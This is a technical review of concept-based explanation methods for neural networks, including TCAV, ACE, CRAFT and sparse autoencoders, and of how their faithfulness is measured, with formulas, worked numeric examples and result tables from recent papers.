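# Limitations of Concept-Based Explanations for Neural Networks and Open Problems in Faithful Attribution

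## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output in terms of properties, or concepts, that a person can recognise, such as "wheel" or "legal language". For each concept, it gives a number for how strongly the network responded to that concept in a particular input, and usually another for how much the concept contributed to the output. Researchers want such explanations because a trained network doesn't provide them itself. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and between two layers the input is represented only by a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. Training determines how each vector is computed from the previous one, but nobody assigns meanings to the numbers. Researchers have to discover any meaning they have by studying the trained network, which is called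 the base network of the explanation.

### Where the evidence lies and what it is

Attribution, an older family of methods, shows which parts of the input affect the output but not what concepts those parts represent. For an image classifier, the simplest version takes the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and draws the results as a heatmap. Bright regions mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. The same calculation on a text gives a score for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

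*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) illustrates the difference between heatmaps and concept-based explanations with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a standard image classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap shows which region drove the decision but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's concept-based method identified the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in training pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to clear snow, so the classifier may have learned to associate both with shovels. This explanation may be wrong, but it is a specific claim about the classifier that researchers can test.

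Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested heatmaps in a setting where the right answer was known. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to see whether each one relied on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers studied heatmaps from two common methods and rated how much the object and the caption had each mattered to the classifier. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study was small, with three classes and two heatmap methods. However, the result is worse than it looks, because the caption was at the bottom of the picture, and its location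 alone should have made the question much easier.

### From hand-picked examples to learned dictionaries

In the same paper Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the first of the methods that lead to present practice. The user collects pictures of a concept, say striped things, and a set of random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the activation vectors of the two sets at a chosen layer, and the direction v perpendicular to its boundary stands for the concept. If f is the part of the network that leads from that layer to the score for "zebra", the sensitivity of the score to the concept is the derivative in that direction:

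S = ∇f(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that pushing the activation slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra score for nearly every zebra picture. Even a random set of pictures yields some direction v, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training against different random pictures, typically 500 times. They discarded a concept unless its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5.

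TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and supplied examples for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, passes each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, discards outliers and gives each group a TCAV score. In a widely used classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. They acknowledged that "concept" is hard to define precisely and instead listed three desirable properties: a concept should mean something to people, its examples should look alike, and it should matter to the prediction. Only the last property concerns the network, so a method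 can do well on the first two while describing only how people sort images.

ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, so it cannot represent a segment that contains both grass and a wheel. CRAFT, the method behind the astronaut example, uses non-negative matrix factorisation to write the activation vector of each image crop as a sum of concept directions with non-negative coefficients. It then rates the concepts with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from variation in each concept's coefficient.

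*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods solve one problem under different restrictions. Each takes a matrix A whose rows are activation vectors, and looks for a dictionary V of directions and a table U of coefficients that minimize the difference between A and UVᵀ. ACE allows one direction per row of U, CRAFT forbids negative numbers, and principal component analysis, an older statistical technique, requires the directions to be perpendicular. On the last layer of one standard classifier, principal component analysis rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 under CRAFT's restriction and 0.66 under ACE's. It was also by far the least stable when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images. The data and the network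 were the same throughout, so part of what a person sees in a list of concepts comes from the restriction the method's designer chose.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual source of concepts today, fit the same scheme. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of its units, or latents, has one dictionary direction, which may or may not match a concept. The method spread through work on language models, where individual neurons had proved hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons and so spreads each property over many of them. If every input involves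 only a few properties, a method that looks for sparse sums might recover their directions.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), on models whose activation vectors had 512 or 1,024 entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies on language alone in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

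### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Researchers run a trained base network, with its weights frozen, over a large body of text or images and store the activation vector h at one chosen layer for every token or image. Gao and colleagues used activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected to find many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

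The SAE then encodes each vector:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

E is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z holds one coefficient for each latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in h. From these coefficients the decoder rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = Dz + b = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The dictionary directions are the columns d₁, d₂, … of the matrix D. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder does not reconstruct.

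Most of the coefficients must be zero if a person is to read the result, and there are two main ways to bring that about. The older one adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all coefficients, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of the directions, since training could otherwise lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

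The L1 penalty shrinks every active coefficient and removes the smallest ones. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and its best coefficient without a penalty would be a. With the penalty, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is below λ/2. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. With TopK, the number of latents active on an input, L0, is simply k, whereas with the L1 penalty the researcher has to find a λ that gives the desired L0. *Beyond the Hard Budget*, a study of SAEs for image models, gives nearly the same method, so these formulas aren't specific to language.

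Next comes the concept attribution, a number for how much each latent contributed to an output. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum of the activations, h·w, as a class score is when h feeds the network's last linear layer. Replacing h with its reconstruction plus the error gives

h·w = z₁(d₁·w) + z₂(d₂·w) + … + b·w + e·w

and the contribution of latent i is zᵢ(dᵢ·w), its coefficient times the effect of its direction on the output. The last two terms belong to no latent. Deeper inside an ordinary network the path from h to the output is not linear, and researchers fall back on derivatives or on ablation, which means removing a latent and observing the change in the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responded to apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was that of the letter "s", which is what one would expect after an apostrophe in English.

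At this point a latent is still only a number in a list. To give it a meaning, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active, and a person or a language model looks at them and writes a label. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write the label and then use it to predict the latent's activity on other texts. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In one of their dictionaries, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, although both labels sound clear.

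### A small example with numbers

Let the activation be h = (3, 1), and let the output be the score for "school bus", computed as h·w with w = (1, 2). The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Suppose an SAE has the dictionary directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the labels "wheel" and "yellow", and no offsets. (A real dictionary has far more directions than h has entries.) The encoder gives the coefficients 3 and 1, the decoder rebuilds h exactly, and the contributions are

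wheel: 3 × 1 = 3

yellow: 1 × 2 = 2

They add up to 5. Removing "wheel" changes the activation to (0, 1) and lowers the score to 2, a drop of 3 that matches the attribution for "wheel".

A sensitivity measure like the one TCAV uses ranks the concepts differently. The derivatives are 2 for "yellow" and 1 for "wheel", so a small step in the "yellow" direction raises the score twice as much as an equal step in the "wheel" direction. Both rankings are correct, because "wheel" contributed more to this output and "yellow" has the larger effect per unit. A reader who sees only a column headed "importance" cannot tell which ranking it shows.

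### Faithfulness, interpretability and completeness

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call an explanation interpretable if people can understand it and faithful if it reflects the base network's internal computation. To test faithfulness, they use a surrogate, a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone. They count the explanation as completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output on every input. This criterion is workable but weaker than their definition, because two different computations can produce the same outputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the stricter definition and ask for evidence that the explanation identifies computations the original model uses.

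An explanation is complete if its attributions sum exactly to the output. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) seek completeness at two levels: the concepts' contributions should add up to the class score, and the pixels' contributions should add up to each concept's activity. They build their classifier from B-cos layers so that both sums hold by construction. In ConceptSHAP, an earlier method that Kumar and Ahuja review, the "completeness score" instead measures how well a set of concepts suffices to recover the network's predictions, so a high score does not mean that any contributions sum to the output.

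An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. In the school bus example, reporting 1 for "wheel" and 4 for "yellow" would be complete, because 1 + 4 = 5, but unfaithful, because removing "wheel" lowers the score by 3. For a classifier with a thousand neurons before its last linear layer, an explanation could list each neuron's activation times its weight. Together with the offset, these values add up to the class score exactly and describe what that layer computes, but nobody can interpret the list if the neurons are like the one that fired for citations and Korean text. "Wheel contributed 3" is faithful about "wheel" but incomplete, because it leaves out the two fifths of the score that come from "yellow".

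The remaining combination, an explanation that people understand but that misdescribes the network, is the most harmful because readers have no sign that it is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory accounts of its mechanism, both of which appeared valid. At least one account must be wrong, but readers cannot tell which from the accounts alone.

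Kumar and Ahuja hold that simplifying an explanation for the reader inevitably makes it less faithful. The toy example avoids this only because two directions are enough to reconstruct everything. In a real SAE, the loss of faithfulness is hard to see from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction with few latents and has no term for what people understand or what the base network does next. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible activation could reconstruct each input perfectly with a single latent but would have no interesting structure.

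### Where in the pipeline faithfulness can be lost

The losses can begin with the choice of layer and data. In their work on CRAFT, Fel and colleagues found that concepts that are distinct at one layer merge at another, so an explanation drawn from a single layer may combine concepts that the network separates elsewhere. A property that is rare in the collected data may get no latent.

Encoding also introduces error. The encoder produces all the coefficients in one pass, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work showing that its output can fall short of the best sparse code for a given input. The sparsity rule then removes every latent below the cutoff, including any that carried information the base network uses later. After decoding, the reconstruction error still affects the original network's output, through the term e·w in the simple case, but no concept in the explanation accounts for it.

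A concept's score can be computed exactly for a linear output, but it must be estimated when several non-linear layers follow, and a derivative, an ablation and a contribution may give different results. Showing examples of a concept also involves approximation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object to the common practice of illustrating a concept with image crops or enlarged low-resolution heatmaps, because neither follows from the computation that activated the concept.

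The last part of the explanation is the label, which is the only part most readers will remember. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to be tested on inputs that should activate the latent and on similar ones that should not. For example, a latent labelled "wheel" might respond to any dark circle. The sentence "the network recognised a wheel" would then be false, even though the latent's reported contribution of 3 would be correct.

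## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

If an explanation assigns "wheel" a contribution of 3 in a real classifier, researchers don't know the true contribution, so they have to test the explanation indirectly, through the network's outputs. Some delete concepts and measure how much the output falls. Others use a surrogate to predict the output from the explanation alone. Researchers who work on language models mostly replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network then predicts text. These tests can conflict, and an explanation can do well on any one of them while being wrong in some other respect.

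### Deleting concepts

If an explanation ranks the concepts correctly, removing the top ones should damage the prediction most. *FACE* (2025), which introduces a concept-extraction method for image classifiers, tests this in a typical way. It sets the k most important concepts to zero, rebuilds the activations from the rest, and records the classifier's accuracy. It repeats this for increasing k, and the area above the accuracy curve is the deletion score. For the insertion score, it starts with every concept at zero and adds the most important ones first.

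*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a network designed to compute its predictions from concepts correctly classified 76.46% of a set of bird pictures. Accuracy fell to 7.58% when the researchers removed the concepts with the largest contributions, and to 27.24% when they removed the same number at random from those with positive contributions. Ranking concepts by contribution therefore provides some information, but random removal also lowered accuracy by 49 points, so most of the 69-point drop would have occurred with a poor ranking too.

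It is unclear what removing a concept means. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, CRAFT sets its coefficient to zero, and CDISCO zeroes the network weights associated with it. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a replacement value should remove the whole concept without changing the others, and that the usual choices are not guaranteed to do this. The choice of value also changes how much the score drops. In the school bus example, setting the coefficient of "wheel" to zero lowers the score by 3. If the average coefficient over the data is 2, setting it to that average lowers the score by only 1.

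*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes zero as an arbitrary point and prefers to replace activations with averages or values taken from other inputs. These replacements delete only the information that varies across the data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds that any replacement can withhold information from later layers and also mislead them, an effect the paper calls "spoofing". It proposes using the constant that damages the predictions least, which reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it.

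Deleting a concept can also produce activations unlike any the network normally computes, so accuracy may drop because the activations are unusual rather than because the concept is missing. Researchers had the same problem earlier when they deleted pixels. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a test, ROAR, that retrains the network on the altered images to separate the two causes, and a later study that found the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class.

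Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that the same thing happens inside networks. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can give a point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The researchers tested three common kinds of intervention, including inserting SAE reconstructions, and found a shift in all three. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is worse if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave dormant, and the output may still look just as the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

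Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests on both grounds. But strange activations matter much less at the last linear layer, because zeroing a coefficient there always lowers the class score by exactly that concept's contribution. Their own measure works only at that layer. The objection about strange activations is much stronger at earlier layers, or when the concept is deleted from the pixels.

Deletion and insertion tests can favor different explanations even if concepts can be removed perfectly. Suppose a network scores "bus" by taking the larger of "wheel" and "window" and adding half of "yellow", and all three have the value 1. The score is 1.5. Deleting "wheel" changes nothing, because "window" still has the value 1, while deleting "yellow" lowers the score to 1. An explanation that ranks "yellow" first therefore does better on the deletion test. But "wheel" alone gives a score of 1 and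 "yellow" alone only 0.5, so an explanation that ranks "wheel" first does better on the insertion test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur among three established criteria for explanations based on input features. They conclude that which explanation scores best depends partly on the criterion, so evaluators have to justify their choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose. Comparing results between papers is even harder, because importance scores can be compared only on the same set of concepts, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, who use a deletion test, note.

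### Predicting the output from the explanation

A surrogate test does not change the model's activations. Kumar and Ahuja require the surrogate to be simple, because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. They also require it to use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. Finally, the comparison should cover all classes, since an explanation can be right about the top class and wrong about all the others.

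Two older surrogates fail all three. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activation from the concepts, which ICE finds by matrix factorisation as CRAFT does, and passes it through the network's own last layer. ConceptSHAP's surrogate uses an additional two-layer network, trained to do the rebuilding. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, so replacing them all with random numbers would not change the result.

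Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, starts from how a last linear layer works. Apart from a constant offset, the score of class i is the activation h times a weight vector fᵢ, which can be rewritten as

yᵢ = h·fᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ × (h · fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖)

The bracket measures how far h extends in the direction of fᵢ, and ‖fᵢ‖ is the length of fᵢ. The layer thus already has the form of an explanation with one concept per class, with the length as its importance. SURF applies this form to any concept explanation:

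ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + …

Here cᵢₖ is the strength of concept k in the input and αᵢₖ its importance for class i. The surrogate has nothing to train.

Two numbers then compare the surrogate with the network. SURF-MAE is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all inputs and classes. SURF-EMD first converts the scores to probabilities p and p̂, and for each input takes

½(|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …)

If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this error is 0.2, meaning that the surrogate puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja report the error for both raw scores and probabilities because each has a weakness. Raw scores have a different scale in every network, and averaging over them dilutes the predicted class, while the error in probabilities is dominated by the predicted class.

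To check the measures themselves, they made explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they had trained further on the 101 object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. The perfect explanation copies the directions and lengths from the last layer's weights. The partly random one keeps the directions but draws each importance at random between 0 and 1, and the fully random one draws the directions at random as well. The error in the probabilities, averaged over ten runs, was:

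| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP, trained with cross-entropy | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, trained with L1 loss | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

With ConceptSHAP's usual training, a fully random explanation scored far better than a perfect one (0.125 against 0.865, where lower is better). This happened only when error was measured on the probabilities. On the raw scores, the error was 1.97 for the perfect explanation and 168.2 for the random one. The unusually high initial learning rate of 0.1 may also have contributed to the perfect explanation's poor result. Either way, a surrogate that needs training adds its own errors to those of the explanation. ICE's surrogate was insensitive to the random importances, as its design implies.

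SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. This is a weak test, though, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form SURF assumes, so it had to score zero. In the middle column, where the importances were random, the surrogate still chose the network's top class 97.5% of the time, yet the error was almost as large as for a fully random explanation. Part of this error probably arises because importances below 1 can shrink all the class scores, which flattens the probabilities without changing the top class.

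### Seven methods on ResNet-50

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept methods on the same classifier, allowing each five concepts per class. CDISCO finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis. MCD allows a concept to be a subspace of several dimensions, and HU-MCD does the same after segmenting the images. The SAE used the TopK rule with 505 latents, five for each of the 101 classes, and kept five active on each image.

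| Method | Error in probabilities | Error in raw scores | Same top class (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7 | 0.149 |
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2 | 0.366 |

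The SAE was the most faithful by a wide margin, and its explanation gave the network's top class 99.2% of the time. But it still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. The rank correlation was 0.366, where 1 would mean that the surrogate put all classes in the network's order. The explanation could therefore help a reader see why "school bus" ranked first, but much less why "truck" ranked above "lobster". Some of the ranking errors may be unimportant, because the training used label smoothing, which pushes the scores of the wrong classes towards each other and leaves only small differences to rank.

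Kumar and Ahuja blame the weaker results mainly on methods that learn each class's concepts only from pictures of that class, so the concepts fit pictures of other classes badly. Mismatched units probably contribute too. In this benchmark, ICE's importances are TCAV scores and CRAFT's are Sobol indices. Neither is meant as a weight in a sum of class scores, whereas for MCD the researchers computed importances from the last layer's weights, which have the right units by design. CRAFT's 90.6% agreement alongside an error of 0.878 looks like the result of such a mismatch. Kumar and Ahuja could fairly object that a reader can't work out the class score from a Sobol index either, but that is a criticism of the explanation and doesn't show that CRAFT found the wrong concepts.

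The choice of measure also changed a published ranking. The HU-MCD paper claimed, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. Under SURF, HU-MCD was more faithful only when both methods had few concepts, and MCD overtook it as the number grew. Adding concepts did not reliably improve the other methods, and the SAE's error fell at first, then fluctuated.

The evidence for the SAE's lead comes from one layer of one kind of network, and MCD did better in a test with a different architecture and task. The SAE was also very small. It had fewer directions than the 2,048 entries in ResNet-50's last activation vector, whereas SAEs usually have more directions than the vector has entries. SURF works only at the last layer, so the result doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers place most language-model SAEs.

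### Inserting the reconstruction

For those SAEs the usual test replaces the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ and lets the later layers run as before. The researcher then measures the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, includes a common way of scaling the result:

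loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the original model's loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. An SAE that reconstructs the activation perfectly scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Gao and colleagues report that their SAE with 16 million latents avoids 98.2% of the increase in loss that zeroing the activation would cause. Zeroing a whole activation can severely degrade a model, so most reconstructions score well by comparison. If the normal loss were 3 and the zeroed loss 10, a score of 98.2% would still leave the loss 0.126 above normal. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computing power it would take to train a language model that is as good as the one running on the reconstruction.

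The unscaled rise is easier to interpret. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rises from 0.080 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B across nine language models. Since these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the right token's probability was about 8% lower in the first model and 21% lower in the second. In a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the rise fell from 0.115 to 0.065 when the researchers let a single dominant direction of the activations bypass the SAE. Nearly half the rise in that model thus depended on one direction, and the score gives little information about the thousands of latents that a reader would look at.

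Researchers sometimes report only the squared reconstruction error, which takes less computation. Kumar and Ahuja object that it has no clear relation to the error in the output. Gao and colleagues did find a power law between squared error and the rise in loss, but the SAEs they compared for this had the same L0 and differed only in size. When they compared TopK with older methods, TopK improved the loss more than it improved the squared error, so the relation doesn't carry over from one kind of SAE to another.

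A loss score also averages over many predictions, so two models can have the same average but disagree on individual tokens. For this reason, Gao and colleagues also use the KL divergence, which compares the two models' predicted probabilities directly. Like ICE's surrogate, neither measure tests the explanation, because shuffling all the labels and attributions would not change the score. *SAEBench* therefore treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with partly random, frozen components scored nearly as well as trained ones on common metrics.

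### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

A loss measured on a sample of text may be low by chance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, extended the insertion test to give a guarantee about all text from the same source. They assume that the language model and the SAE are fixed beforehand and that the test sequences are drawn independently from that source. They also need a loss with an upper limit, which they get by averaging the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

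The procedure first runs the SAE on separate calibration text, 2.24 million tokens in the main experiments, and collects every latent that is ever among the 64 most active. It then runs the model on N new sequences of 32 tokens, with a reconstruction that may use only latents from this pool. With a probability of at least 95%,

R ≤ A + B + Δη + m

R is the original model's average loss on all text from the source. A is the measured loss with the restricted reconstruction, and B is the average difference in loss between the original model and the same model running on the unrestricted reconstruction. The share of test inputs that need a latent outside the pool is η, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for the language model Llama-3-8B. The margin m allows for sampling error and shrinks as N grows. At layer 30 of that model, with 10,000 sequences, the terms are 6.206,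 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748, which add up to a limit of about 7.92 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if its limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The SAEs they tested for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and layer 30 of Llama-3-8B all met this standard with about 2,000 to 5,000 sequences. They also met it in a stricter version that allows for every possible pool of the same size.

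Guessing at random is a very low standard. At layer 30, the model with the SAE inserted predicted the same most likely token as the original only 67% of the time. At layer 20 the figure was only 36%, yet that layer still passed the stricter version with 450,000 sequences. A certificate therefore rules out a reconstruction that has lost nearly everything, but it doesn't show that the SAE preserves the model's individual predictions.

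Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B failed the test no matter how much text was used. At layer 4, the two models agreed on fewer than 1% of tokens. The SAEs for this model normally keep 192 latents active, but the experiment allowed only 64. This limit may be part of the reason the early layers failed, since raising it from 64 to 128 at layer 30 cut the number of sequences needed from about 5,000 to about 1,000. Results varied much less between layers in GPT-2 Small.

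When the researchers kept each input's coefficients but used one fixed random shuffle to assign them to the wrong latents, the difference in loss rose substantially in all three models. The learned directions therefore matter for the reconstruction, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that a dictionary nobody can interpret could behave the same way. The certificates still held when random tokens replaced 15% of the text, but failed on entirely random text.

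A failed certificate is weak evidence against an SAE. In one test, the researchers dropped every latent that occurred fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. The measured loss at layer 30 stayed at 6.21 bits, but 88.5% of the inputs needed a dropped latent, and the certificate's limit rose to 22.9 bits. The formula adds the full 17 bits for every such input, even if the dropped latent made no difference. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal restrict their claim to predictive behaviour and do not address what a latent means or causes.

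### What a measure for intermediate layers would need

In a middle layer, the output is no longer a weighted sum of the concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to such layers for future work. Using the rest of the network as the surrogate would break their simplicity rule and, as with the loss scores, leave the attributions unused. Infidelity, a criterion for input features that Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison, may be a better starting point. The researcher changes the input many times, predicts each change in the output from the attributions, and averages the squared difference between the predicted and observed changes. With latents in place of input features, this would test the attributions themselves, and a reader could make the predictions by hand.

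The changes would have to leave the reconstruction error alone, or the test would mix the effect of a latent with the effect of everything the SAE missed. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, does this by adding only the difference between two reconstructions:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

The original coefficients are z and the edited ones z′, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in h. This reconstruction error needs a separate test, and inserting the full reconstruction is still suitable for that. Checking whether a newly fitted linear readout can recover the information would not be enough. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the later layers have frozen weights and may process the reconstruction differently.

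The edited activations should also resemble natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained interventions with an added penalty for straying from natural activations, which they present as a first step. The measure should compare the network with and without the SAE at several depths, because a score taken only at the output can't distinguish a poor dictionary from a network that magnifies small errors. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal made this comparison in Llama-3-8B, errors introduced at early layers grew rapidly on the way to the output, while those from late layers stayed nearly constant.

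Finally, the measure would need a test like the one Kumar and Ahuja gave SURF. Random explanations are easy to make at any layer, but a perfect explanation of a middle layer is much harder to make because no single set of weights supplies it. Researchers would probably have to start with networks whose contributions are exact by construction, such as those made of B-cos layers.

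## What does a sparse dictionary leave out or distort?

An SAE can reconstruct an activation well and still account poorly for the output. In the school bus example, the activation is h = (3, 1) and the score is h·w = 5, with w = (1, 2). If the sparsity setting allows only one active latent, the SAE keeps "wheel", which has the larger coefficient, and reconstructs the activation as (3, 0). The reconstruction error is e = (0, 1), with a squared length of 1, while the squared length of h is 3² + 1² = 10. By this measure the SAE has lost only 10% of the activation. But the reconstruction gives a score of 3 instead of 5, so the explanation has lost 40% of the output.

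The percentages differ because the squared error counts all directions equally, while the error's effect on the score is e·w. The same error would leave the score unchanged if w were (1, 0) and remove all of it if w were (0, 2). We therefore can't tell how much of a particular output an SAE's latents account for just from knowing that the SAE explains 90% of the variance in the activations.

### What the reconstruction error contains

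Adding latents reduces the error, but when Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of increasingly large SAEs, the best fit levelled off above zero. They suspected that activations have a component, perhaps something like random noise, that no sparse sum can reproduce.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how well the activation predicts the error, which would be unpredictable if it were pure noise. The tests used published SAEs for three open language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. A linear regression from the activation to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on held-out activations, depending on the SAE. A regression that predicted only the squared length of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that quantity.

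In the school bus example, if the dictionary has no direction for "yellow", the error is always (0, h₂), which a linear regression on h predicts perfectly. If the dictionary has both directions but the SAE drops whichever coefficient is smaller, the error is (0, h₂) on some inputs and (h₁, 0) on others, and no linear function of h reproduces that. A predictable error therefore suggests that the SAE mostly fails by missing certain directions altogether. Engels and colleagues also tested whether the regression was only undoing a general shrinkage of the reconstructions. If so, the cosine similarity between the predicted errors and the activations would have been near 1, but it was about 0.5.

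In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes with the same L0, while the predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew. At other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a user can't expect a bigger dictionary to fix the explanations that were worst to begin with.

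Nonlinear error might still consist of ordinary concepts that the SAE hasn't learned yet. To test this, Engels and colleagues split one SAE's error into its nonlinear and predictable parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. The differences suggest two kinds of error, but they are small.

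When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the language model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. SAE errors seem about as harmful as other changes in directions along which activations naturally vary. An earlier experiment had suggested that they are unusually harmful, because they raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work that Engels and colleagues cite, this excess disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations.

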